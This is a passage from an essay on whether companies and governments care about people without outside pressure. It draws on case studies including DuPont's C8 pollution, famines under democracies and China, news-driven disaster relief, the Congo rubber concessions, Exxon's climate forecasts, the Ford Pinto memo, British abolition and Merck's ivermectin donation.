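These studies are good evidence that outside pressure changes how companies treat people, but much weaker evidence that companies would not care at all without it, because the companies in every study still faced some pressure. After the *Bestfoods* ruling, for example, subsidiaries still had to pay for clean-ups if they could afford to, and another federal law regulated how operating plants disposed of toxic waste.

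An example shows why the remaining pressure matters. Suppose a hundred companies could each stop a leak, the first at a cost of 1, the second at a cost of 2, and so on up to 100. As in the machine guard example, a company acts if the amount it would give up for people's sake plus the expected penalty is at least the cost. In one country, the companies don't care about their neighbours and the expected penalty is 60. In the other, each company would give up 20 purely for its neighbours' sake and the expected penalty is 40. Both governments then reduce the expected penalty by 5.

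| | Companies that don't care | Companies that care |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the leak before the change | 60 | 60 |
| Stop the leak after the change | 55 | 55 |
| Would stop the leak with no penalty | 0 | 20 |

A researcher studying the reduction would find the same result in both countries. Only removing the penalty entirely would reveal the difference. So the 5–9% rise in pollution is compatible with complete indifference, but also with a good deal of concern.

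Differences between owners give a few hints that some care about people beyond what law and profit require. Pollution rose much more at plants with listed parents than in the sample as a whole, so private owners seem to have taken less advantage of their new protection. A family that lives near its factory may not want to poison the river. But Akey and Appel suggest the difference may arise because managers of listed companies receive more of their pay in shares and options. They found that the increase was concentrated in firms whose executives gained most from risk, although they warn that the plants in these smaller groups also differed in other ways. Similarly, fewer people died in the nursing homes under their previous owners, but nobody measured whether those owners knowingly gave up money to achieve this.

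Better evidence comes from the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could afford to stop polluting and was unlikely to face a penalty soon.

### DuPont and the chemical C8

DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. It released the chemical into the Ohio River, the air and unmarked landfills. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the company's choices from thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits.

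By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist knew that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical does not break down and builds up in human blood. In 1981, after learning of eye and nostril defects in rats, DuPont monitored the babies of seven workers who had been exposed to C8 while pregnant. Two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public places near the plant and found C8 in it.

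That May, the heads of DuPont's business units met to discuss whether to stop using C8, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They chose to carry on, and the company more than doubled its production.

Shapira and Zingales estimate what the options were worth in 1984, converting later costs and profits into 1984 dollars.

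| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from using C8 | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of burning the waste | $18.8 million |
| Harm to neighbours' health | At least $369 million |
| Penalties DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Burning the waste would have prevented at least $19 of harm for every dollar spent. The figure for harm counts only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the most exposed districts. It excludes environmental damage and any separate value for pain or disability, so the real harm was probably greater.

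Only the penalties mattered to DuPont's shareholders, and these came very late. In 2005 the company paid about $470 million for a settlement with neighbours, a health study, medical monitoring and a fine. In 2017 it paid $670 million to settle about 3,500 personal claims. Shapira and Zingales discount these sums at 9.8% a year, the return on safe government debt in 1984. At that rate, a dollar due in 2005 was worth about 14 cents in 1984, and a dollar due in 2017 was worth less than 5 cents. The total of more than $1.1 billion was therefore worth about $100 million in 1984.

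Burning the waste would have paid for itself only if the chance of these penalties was above about 19% (18.8 divided by 100). If DuPont had faced the same penalties ten years earlier, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and a chance of just over 7% would have been enough. The ten-year delay therefore weakened the threat as much as a large cut in the penalties would have.

Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's managers must have put the chance of exposure below 19%, because it took four unlikely events to expose the company. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the neighbours' side. DuPont's staff wrote candid emails before they understood that a court could make the company hand them over. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the lawyers used settlement money to pay residents to take part in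 a large health study, which linked C8 to the six diseases. If each event had an independent one-in-two chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

This calculation probably understates the chance of exposure, because it covers only the route by which DuPont was caught. A whistleblower or a different lawsuit might have exposed it instead. The rest of the industry provides better evidence that the risk was low. In 1991 the EPA offered chemical companies reduced penalties if they reported risks they had kept to themselves. They sent in about 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. Evidently other companies had also kept such information from the regulator.

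In the 2017 version of their study, Shapira and Zingales called the pollution a "rational decision" for the company. That describes the result of a cost-benefit calculation, but doesn't prove that anyone at the meeting did one. The 2026 version accepts that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people. The memo about the meeting recorded a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", although it left out important facts.

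How much indifference this case shows depends on what the executives believed. If they expected all of the $369 million of harm, then by refusing to spend $18.8 million to prevent it, they valued a dollar of their neighbours' losses at no more than about 5 cents of the company's money. If they thought there was only a one in ten chance of such harm, the limit rises to about 50 cents. Later, in 1991, DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Uncertainty is a poor excuse for that decision, because a company that cared about its neighbours would have wanted to know whether it was making them ill.

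DuPont took much better care of its workers. After the discovery about the babies, it moved women out of the C8 unit, and it set very low limits on its employees' exposure. The executives at the 1984 meeting were assured that the workers were within these limits, but Shapira and Zingales found that the memo did not discuss what level was safe for the neighbours. The workers knew where they worked and could have sued or quit, whereas the neighbours did not know that C8 existed. The difference could therefore be due to outside pressure, or to genuine concern that extended only to people the managers knew, just as Milgram's participants were more reluctant to hurt a man in the same room.

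Some people inside DuPont did object. Besides the departments that wanted to stop in 1984, one of its lawyers later complained in emails that the company would rather save money than do what was right. The lawyers may have been worried mainly about lawsuits, but that doesn't explain the doctors' position as well. Their concern did not become company policy because the heads of the business units made the decision, and they were worried about losing a very profitable product.

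The executives had little to fear personally either. Of the 29 people on DuPont's board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003, when serious press coverage began. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage that blamed the business executives who had made the decision.

DuPont is the strongest evidence here that a company may do very little for people who can't put pressure on it. It was rich, respected and proud of its environmental record, so unlike Shleifer's struggling factories, it didn't have to cut corners to stay open. But it is a single case, and researchers could study it only because the neighbours sued. If another company had found its chemical in the local tap water in 1984 and quietly bought an incinerator, there would have been no lawsuit to make its documents public.

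## Comparisons of governments that answer to more or fewer people

DuPont's neighbours could not punish the company for polluting their water, because they did not know about it. Many people cannot punish their governments even when they know what has happened. If governments protect people only under pressure, people without a vote or a free press should fare worse than others.

Comparing countries is a weak test of this, because democracies tend to be richer than dictatorships, and rich countries have more doctors and better roads whoever governs them. Even a fair comparison can leave politicians' motives unclear, because elections may frighten selfish politicians into helping people and may also let voters pick politicians who already want to help. In the machine guard example, this means elections can raise both the penalty *p* and *v*, the amount a government would give up purely for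 people's sake.

### Famine under elected governments

The economist Amartya Sen holds that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. A ruler who must win the next election has a strong reason to prevent mass starvation, and a free press reports hunger early enough for the government to act. But Sen told Massing (2003), in *Does Democracy Avert Famine?*, that people would be wrong to think democracy solves chronic hunger.

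Critics point to the Indian state of Bihar in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. Whether these were famines depends on the definition. One set of criteria, quoted in the online discussion *has a famine ever taken place in a functioning democracy*, requires more than two deaths a day for every 10,000 people, as well as widespread malnutrition and food shortages. By that standard, a district of a million people where 5,000 died in a month would not be in famine. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) counts Malawi among the countries that averted a famine. But it also includes Ethiopia and Eritrea, which it calls entirely undemocratic, so some governments prevent famine without having to face voters.

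Crooked Timber adds that a democratic government can starve a group of citizens it does not care about, and mentions the Irish famine of the 1840s, when few Irish people could vote for the British Parliament that governed them. The coalition model predicts this danger, because a leader has little reason to help people whose support she doesn't need. Plümper and Neumayer (2007) argue in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* that doing nothing about a famine can be politically rational. Suppose hunger threatens 2% of voters, and the taxes needed to feed them would lose the government the votes of another 3%. A party that wanted only to win would let the 2% starve, unless enough other voters were horrified. A small minority's safety may therefore depend on whether other voters care about its members.

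Pressure from abroad can leave people worse off. Grossman (2024), in *No relief*, argues that leaders who depend on foreign aid sometimes refuse emergency help because they want to look competent to donors. A drought develops slowly, so asking for help suggests that the government failed to prepare.

### Why China's famine struck the areas that grew more food

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside. China had neither contested elections nor a free press, so the famine fits Sen's claim. But in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found a pattern that neither a general food shortage nor indifferent rulers alone would explain.

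After the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories a day for each person. Meng and colleagues estimate that an average of 804 would have prevented mass deaths, and that 1,871 would have supported heavy labour and healthy children. People starved because the food was very unevenly distributed. Provinces that grew more grain per person had about the same death rates as others in normal years, but higher death rates during the famine.

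Officials at the time exaggerated harvests, which could have produced a false pattern, so Meng and colleagues estimated each province's harvest from its weather, land and population. They also counted how many people born in each year were still alive in 1990 and found the same pattern across 511 counties.

Their explanation is the way the government collected grain. It tried to take everything a region grew beyond what its people needed to eat and plant. It set each region's quota in advance, based on harvests from two or more years earlier, and did not lower the quota enough when the harvest failed. Meng and colleagues illustrate the result with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of food. The government knows that harvests will be 20% lower one year in five, and sets quotas that would give all three places about the same amount on average.

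| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | Gives 106 | Gives 29 | Receives 134 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year, people in region A starve although they grew twice what they needed. The country as a whole has 336 tons and needs only 300. The government in this example gives everyone's consumption equal weight. Its mistake was to fix the quotas before the harvest, but someone who saw only the deaths might conclude that it didn't care about region A.

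The real government was less even-handed. It protected food supplies in the cities and exported grain to pay for industrial equipment. It also limited what it could learn about the harvests. A purge in 1957 removed many of the officials who could have estimated them, and Mao Zedong cut top leadership meetings from twice a week to six a year. He and his followers refused to believe reports of poor harvests. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of a possible famine, but that year the government took 24% of the harvest, up from 19% the year before.

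Meng and colleagues attribute 32–43% of the famine deaths to the rigid quotas. This range includes both deaths caused by taking too much grain and deaths caused by the delay in sending it back, which they could not separate. Other causes, including the policies of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise quickly, could account for the rest.

The leaders had selfish reasons to keep the peasants alive, because the Communist Party drew its main support from the countryside. In 1957 Mao had warned officials not to take too much grain the way Stalin had. So the famine was probably not a calculated decision to sacrifice peasants who were of no use to the government. But most governments that cared about them would have investigated the first reports of hunger. China's did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the deaths. In 1961 it ended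 the famine by sending grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves. At the survival ration above, this could feed about 365 million people for a year.

China's leaders avoided finding out what they were doing to people, just as DuPont's executives put off a health study until someone sued. A free press would have made it harder for China's leaders to avoid finding out, even with no election due.

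### Disasters that miss the evening news

*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) compared how Indian states responded to floods and poor harvests. States distributed more food and spent more on relief where more people bought newspapers and where governments faced stronger electoral pressure. But people who read newspapers may be better educated and better organised, and might have got more help even without newspapers.

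In the United States, newspapers write less about a member of Congress when few of their readers live in that member's district. Redrawing district boundaries changes how many readers live there, for reasons that have little to do with how well informed the voters are. Snyder and Strömberg used these changes in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* to estimate the effects of coverage. They found that less coverage left voters knowing less about their representatives, and that it also affected what politicians did and what policies resulted.

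News coverage can even determine whether people on another continent get help. In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government sent no relief to the storm's victims. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, a similar storm had killed 250 people in India. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which made its victims eligible for aid.

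In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) tested whether news coverage affects American relief, using about 5,200 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. Severe disasters get more coverage and more relief, so simply comparing disasters with and without coverage would prove little. They instead used the Olympic Games, which fill the news but are unrelated to how severe a disaster in another country is. A disaster during the Games was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the evening news and 6 points less likely to receive American relief, a large difference given that only 19% of all disasters received any. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day.

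The result was just as strong without the four summer Games that caused political disputes, which might have distracted the officials themselves. Eisensee and Strömberg also found that disasters got less relief when the networks gave more time to the day's three biggest stories. The estimated effect of coverage barely changed when they left out the one-third of disasters with the most competing news, when a national crisis was most likely to be occupying officials.

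News coverage has little effect on relief for the worst disasters, which get it anyway, or for minor ones, which rarely get it. Across all disasters, coverage probably raises the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For borderline disasters, which make the news only when there is little other news, the estimate is about 70 points, with a wide margin of error.

An ambassador in India does not need American television to learn about a storm there, so officials were probably responding to more than new information. Eisensee and Strömberg suggest that officials may want good publicity or face lobbying from citizens. Officials may also take coverage as a sign that the public considers the disaster important, and a conscientious official could do that without fearing anyone.

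Even if officials thought only of publicity, the pressure came from Americans who had little to gain from helping Indian storm victims. In a survey that Eisensee and Strömberg cite, Americans rated the priority of foreign disaster relief at 7.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. So officials can help for self-interested reasons because voters care about the victims for their own sake.

Their data also suggest that officials sometimes help without television pressure. The networks' evening news covered only 12% of the disasters, so more than a third of those that received relief got no such coverage. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of kindness, since newspapers may have covered these disasters and the rules require relief to serve American interests.

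People in slow disasters can rely less on the press than people in sudden ones. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage must kill about 39,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles published since 2016 by news organisations in 123 countries and found that foreign disaster coverage still favours earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. This is a problem for Sen's argument, which depends on the press reporting famine, although newspapers probably cover hunger in their own country more than hunger abroad.

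Voters also reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, according to a study of American elections summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021). Yet each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. A government that cared only about votes would spend very little on preparedness, so the spending that does occur needs another explanation, such as concern for future victims, professional standards or lobbying by contractors.

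Whether people get help can also depend on how they vote. Farkas and Kim (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, combined records from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the US disaster agency, with models of where flooding occurred. The agency's staff were 4 percentage points less likely to flag a county's floods when the county was one standard deviation (a measure of how much counties typically differ) less politically aligned with the president. These staff are not elected, but they seem to anticipate what the president wants.

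### Infant deaths in democracies and dictatorships

Governments affect many more lives through clinics and clean water than through disaster relief. *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Infant Mortality Revisited* (2003) found that infants were less likely to die in democracies than in dictatorships at every level of economic development, so wealth alone did not explain the difference.

In *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, Ross (2006) objected that such studies tended to leave out dictatorships with good records. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 infants die in each of five dictatorships, 100 in each of five others, and 75 in the average democracy. The ten dictatorships also average 75. But if the five with fewer deaths are missing from the data, the rest average 100, and democracy appears to save 25 infants in every 1,000.

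Once Ross corrected for this and other flaws, he found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child deaths. His data covered 169 countries from 1970 to 2000, and child deaths fell about as fast in dictatorships as in democracies, according to *Democracy not good at helping poor people* (2006). Democracies spent more on health and education, but the benefits seemed to go to middle- and high-income people.

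This is the best evidence here against the claim that governments protect people only when they must answer to them, but it doesn't show that dictators care. Olson's settled bandit would also want healthy children, because they grow up to pay taxes. Vaccines and foreign aid can also make saving a child so cheap that even a ruler who cares very little will do it.

Kudamatsu (2012), in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, found a clearer benefit by comparing babies born to the same mother before and after her country became democratic. This controls for lasting differences between families, such as the mother's education, that could distort a comparison of national averages. In surveys from 28 African countries, about one in ten babies died in infancy. Kudamatsu estimates that the rate fell by 1.2 percentage points after democratisation, or 12% of the average,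 having estimated a fall of 1.8 points in an earlier draft.

With a couple of exceptions, infant deaths did not fall in this way where a dictator won multiparty elections or where a new leader took power undemocratically. So neither holding elections nor replacing the ruler seems to have been enough on its own. That fits the idea that rulers help people when they could lose office. But voters who remove a dictator may also choose someone who cares more about them.

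Kudamatsu and Ross can both be right. *Where has democracy helped the poor* (2024), a later study that Ross co-wrote, again found no significant average effect across countries. But child deaths fell faster after democratisation in 21 countries, more slowly in 8, and at about the same rate in 32. Madagascar had 29% fewer deaths than estimated under continued dictatorship, and Chile had almost 50% more. Most of the large improvements were in sub-Saharan Africa, the region Kudamatsu studied, and in formerly communist countries.

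Newer evidence from Africa also weakens Ross's suggestion that democracy mainly helps people who are already better off. Ho, Mabeu and Pongou (2026), whose study PoliSciData summarises, compared twins with babies born singly between 1960 and 2016. Twins are more likely to die in infancy, and democracy narrowed the gap, probably because democratic governments provided more basic health services, which help the frailest babies most.

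### Testing the coalition model

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues argued that any benefits of democracy come mostly from the size of the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. But countries with large coalitions usually also have a free press, independent courts and other features of democracy, so it is hard to tell which of these protects people.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a mistake in how the model's creators had tried to separate them. Suppose a country's public services depend on coalition size *W* and on its level of democracy *D*:

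services = *aW* + *bD*.

Because the two usually go together, *D* = *cW* + *r*, where *r* is the part of democracy that coalition size does not predict. The model's creators controlled only for this leftover part. Substituting for *D* gives

services = (*a* + *bc*)*W* + *br*.

The test therefore estimates the effect of coalition size as *a* + *bc* instead of *a*. If coalition size had no effect (*a* = 0), but *b* were 10 and *c* were 0.8, the test would still show an effect of 8. Clarke and Stone argued that coalition size did not predict public services once they controlled for democracy properly.

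The model's creators accepted the statistical criticism. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues ran new tests that controlled directly for other elements of democracy, and still concluded that coalition size matters. The dispute is about which part of democracy makes governments behave better, and neither side's tests measure whether leaders care about the people they serve.

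### Governments as polluters

Governments also run power plants, hospitals and waterworks that can harm people. They have no shareholders, so if organisations neglected people mainly for profit, public plants should be cleaner than private ones.

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, found that publicly owned facilities in the United States broke environmental rules more often than private ones. The study covered more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9% more likely than similar private ones to be breaking clean air rules, and 20% more likely to have committed a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14% more violations of health standards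 than private ones.

Regulators were also less likely to penalise public bodies. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the usual penalties work less well on governments. A city that installs a better water filter may have to raise bills, which annoys voters. A city can also ask friendly politicians to intervene with the regulator, and the regulator may suffer politically for punishing another government agency.

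The lighter penalties could explain the extra violations even if public and private managers care equally about the people living nearby. Public plants may also have older equipment or serve poorer areas, although Konisky and Teodoro tried to compare similar facilities. So the study is weak evidence that public managers care less than private ones, but good evidence that removing the profit motive does not by itself make an organisation careful.

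Voters who drink the water can't easily make up for lenient regulators, because they can't taste most contaminants and depend on the utility to test for them. Public utilities were 29% more likely than private ones to break monitoring rules.

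## Case histories of unchecked power, unforced help and AI developers

A case history can prove that something is possible and show how it came about, but not how often it happens. One organisation that made a real sacrifice for strangers would disprove the claim that organisations never care about people, but it wouldn't show that most of them do. Famous cases are also unrepresentative, because historians and journalists write more about atrocities and heroism than about ordinary conduct.

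Motives are hard to determine even in a well-documented case. An organisation may help people because its members have consciences, because voters demand it or because it wants a good reputation.

### Companies that ruled countries

In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company, a trading company with shareholders in London, the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The famine of 1770 killed roughly a third of the population, according to *The Bengal Famine of 1770 and State Formation in Two Spaces* (2023). History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* describes the famine as "massive but poorly documented", so the number is uncertain. Most scholars think the Company, which controlled nearly all the administration, did not directly cause the famine but did little to relieve it. The 2023 paper argues that the British did cause it.

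Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, told the directors that the Company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. He explained that collectors had "violently kept up" the revenue. If a third of the taxpayers had died, each survivor was paying on average about 50% more than before the famine.

The peasants of Bengal could not vote the Company out. Its shareholders and the British government could punish it, but they wanted more money from Bengal. The shareholders expected dividends, and from 1767 the Company had to pay the government £400,000 a year. Olson's settled bandit would have cut taxes until farming recovered, but many of the Company's officials hoped to make a fortune quickly and go home. So the famine shows that a company with a government's powers can neglect people on a huge scale. It is weaker evidence of how the Company would have behaved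 if nobody had been pressing it for money.

King Leopold II of Belgium had fewer people to answer to. According to VoxEU, he ruled the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908, after promising the other European powers that he would end the slave trade and allow free trade there. When the invention of the pneumatic tyre raised demand for rubber, he granted two large areas in the north to Abir and Anversoise, private companies in which he was the majority shareholder.

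*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the companies operated. Each man had to deliver about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, which in one area took ten days out of every fourteen. Armed sentries whipped, imprisoned or killed men who brought too little, and held their families hostage. The companies recruited these sentries from other parts of the Congo so that they would be willing to hurt the villagers. Soldiers had to produce a human hand for every bullet they used. Around one post, the company imprisoned 44 village chiefs in one month.

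An estimated 10 million people, about half the population, died across the Congo between 1880 and 1920. Many died of hunger and disease because men collecting rubber could not tend their fields.

Abir and Anversoise had almost exhausted the wild rubber by 1905, after 13 years, although their contracts ran for 30 and 50 years. Under Olson's theory, such long contracts should have led to more restraint. But the companies' European agents earned more when they collected more rubber, so the agents had little reason to spare the vines or the workers for their successors. A company can therefore treat people worse than even its owners' long-term interests would justify.

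Lowes and Montero also measured the lasting damage. Leopold's officials knew little about the interior, so they drew the concessions' borders along the edges of river basins. Villages just inside a border were much like villages just outside it in rainfall, soil and earlier customs, which makes the borders a natural experiment. Today, people who live just inside the former concessions have less education, less wealth and worse health than people who live just outside.

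This may be partly because the companies replaced uncooperative chiefs with men who would enforce the quotas. Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the border of one concession, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs inside the former concession were 35 percentage points less likely to have won an election, and they did less to maintain roads and schools. However, people from these villages were more trusting and more willing to share money. Lowes and Montero suggest that villagers learned to rely on one another because they couldn't rely on their chiefs.

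The companies left in 1906, when the rubber was running out and Europeans were condemning their methods, so it is hard to say whether public anger alone would have made them leave. Belgium took over the colony in 1908, but *After Red Rubber* documents further violence by concession companies and soldiers up to 1914. The Congolese had no vote in Belgium's parliamentary elections.

The Congo is evidence of what a company can get its employees to do when the ruler who should restrain it shares in the profits. It is poor evidence that organisations are worse than individuals, though, because one man owned the colony and most of the shares.

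### What Exxon's scientists forecast

The AI researcher Stuart Russell uses fossil fuel companies as an example of powerful agents whose goals conflict with people's interests. ExxonMobil is the best-documented of these companies. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares every global warming forecast found in the company's internal documents and its scientists' publications with the temperatures that followed. There were 16 forecasts, made between 1977 and 2003.

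Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, meaning that known uncertainties could explain the difference between the predicted and actual warming. On average, the company's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as university and government scientists did. They also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would be detectable by 2000, give or take five years.

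In public, the company cast doubt on this kind of work. Fortune (2023) reports that its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in 1999 that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation". A company spokesman, Todd Spitler, responded to the study by saying that people who talk about what "Exxon Knew" are wrong. He told Scientific American that the company's understanding had developed along with everyone else's, and that the company had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers public.

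This is a good answer to the charge that ExxonMobil hid its research, but it doesn't explain why the company's executives contradicted that research. Two of the study's authors have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature record. Raymond may have believed what he said. If so, he disagreed with his own scientists, whose forecasts Exxon had circulated widely among its managers in 1982.

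ExxonMobil's continued oil sales are weak evidence that it didn't care about people. If it had stopped selling oil, its rivals would have supplied most of its customers, so it would have sacrificed a lot for a small benefit. That doesn't excuse its attacks on climate science, which made a law to limit everyone's emissions less likely. Such a law would have addressed the problem without putting any one company at a disadvantage. ExxonMobil had little to fear at the time, because many of the people warming would hurt most lived in other countries or were not yet born.

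### The Ford memo

The best-known story of a company putting a price on its customers' lives is largely wrong. It concerns the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could leak and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In a typical version, given in *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017), Ford valued a life at $200,000 and expected 180 people to burn to death and 180 more to suffer serious burns. It then supposedly chose to pay $49.5 million in lawsuits rather than $137 million for an $11 change to 11 million cars.

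Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the analysis for the federal safety regulator, to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The analysis concerned all American cars rather than the Pinto, and had nothing to do with lawsuits. The $200,000 was the regulator's estimate of what a death cost society.

The story's numbers should have made people suspicious. Ford built only about 3 million Pintos in ten years, and 11 million cars at $11 each come to $121 million, not $137 million. The $137 million also included light trucks.

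Schwartz also wrote that 27 people were known to have died in Pinto fires after rear-end crashes, far fewer than the popular estimates. A WardsAuto journalist who had repeated the story about exploding Pintos published a correction after a Ford manager told him about Schwartz's article.

Schwartz did accept that Ford had turned down safer designs for the Pinto's tank partly because of their cost. But all carmakers balance safety against cost, since few people could afford the safest possible car. Even a company that cared about its customers would have to decide how much to spend on protecting them.

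In the popular story, Ford counted only what it would have to pay in court, which would be amoral in the sense used here. In the real analysis, it counted the whole estimated cost of a death to society, much like the imaginary company that counted $70,000 for every injury it prevented. But Ford was using the calculation to argue against regulation, so it is not evidence of concern for people either.

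### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, freed the slaves in its colonies in the 1830s and spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. At the start, British ships carried about half of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. By 1850 their share had fallen to 15%. About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mainly from disease.

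Kaufmann and Pape estimate that it cost Britain 1.78% of its national income a year for sixty years.

| Source of the loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal effort | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Slave trade and supplies for slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
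| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |

These items add up to 1.95%, so some of them presumably overlap. Most of the cost was business that British firms would have done if the slave trade and slavery had continued. The historian Alan Lester points out that British campaigners for a memorial to the navy's patrols have wrongly attributed the whole cost to the patrols, which account for at most 0.05%. He also objects to the claim that the navy simply freed the people it rescued, because many had to serve as apprentices or soldiers.

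Lester is right about the patrols, but profit a country gives up for other people's sake is as much a sacrifice as money it spends. The lost business is harder to estimate, because merchants who left the slave trade could invest in something else. Even half of Kaufmann and Pape's figure would be much more than rich countries now spend on foreign aid. From 1975 to 1996, aid that recipients did not have to spend on the donor's goods averaged 0.23% of donors' national income.

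Few people in Britain gained from the campaign against the slave trade. Its main supporters were Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England, who paid higher taxes and sugar prices like everyone else. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned Parliament to end the trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

The Dissenters' motives were mixed. They believed that Africans were God's children, but many also feared that God would punish England for slavery, which is a self-interested motive rather than concern for the slaves themselves. Some thought the loss of the American colonies had been such a punishment. The Dissenters also saw slavery as part of a corrupt system, run by the aristocracy and the established church, that oppressed them at home. Kaufmann and Pape think the Dissenters were willing to sacrifice so much because of this combination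 of motives, and that sympathy for foreigners alone would rarely be enough.

Most politicians went along with abolition for other reasons. In the years before 1807, only about thirty members of the House of Commons opposed slavery out of religious conviction. Others hoped abolition would make an unpopular Parliament look more legitimate. Blackburn adds in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that the British expected the United States to end slave imports soon and did not want it to claim the moral credit.

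After Parliament gave more people the vote in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of the electorate. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the two main parties were 4 to 16 percentage points apart. A party leading by 6 points would lose its lead if 3% of all voters, or about one Dissenter in seven, changed sides. It was therefore safer for a government to pursue slave traders than to ignore them.

But other voters could limit how much the country sacrificed. From 1835 to 1846, Britain protected sugar grown by free workers in its colonies from cheaper slave-grown sugar. This protection cost consumers at least £5 million a year, and Parliament ended it in 1846 after a mass campaign. Brazil and Cuba then grew more sugar and bought more slaves, even as British warships tried to stop the slave ships.

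The patrols survived, although the navy needed ships for wars elsewhere. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises a study of parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan found that ideology was the main factor explaining how members voted. This suggests that conviction mattered inside Parliament as well as among voters, although a member could have adopted his views to please his constituents.

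Lester says Kaufmann and Pape reached the same conclusion as an earlier historian, who called the British effort "more the humanitarianism of self-interest than anything else". That describes many of the politicians better than the people who pressed them to act. Britain's campaign shows that a government can make large sacrifices for people who can't vote if enough voters care about them. American disaster relief follows the same pattern on a much smaller scale. In both cases the government's concern was partly a means to other ends, and it depended on citizens who cared about the people being helped for their own sake.

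### Merck's free drug

Merck, an American drug company, made a large gift that no law or voter required. Flies near rivers, mostly in Africa, spread the parasitic worm that causes river blindness. In the late 1970s William Campbell, a scientist at Merck, suggested that ivermectin, a drug the company was developing for animals, might also work against the worm in people. Trials in the 1980s showed that it did, and that patients needed only one or two doses a year.

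The people who needed the drug could not afford it. Merck asked governments and aid agencies to pay, but none agreed. In 1987 its chief executive, Roy Vagelos, announced that the company would give the drug away to everyone who needed it, for as long as they needed it. The programme has continued for decades since he retired.

Some of this may have been in Merck's interest. The gift brought excellent publicity, and it probably pleased scientists Merck wanted to hire and keep. Breaking such a public promise would have made the company look terrible, so the programme's long life is weaker evidence of concern than it seems.

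The decision to run the trials is better evidence of Merck's motives, because few outsiders would have noticed if the company had dropped the idea. Merck knew the patients were poor, and a bad reaction in humans could have hurt sales of the animal drug. Even so, it may have hoped an aid agency would eventually pay.

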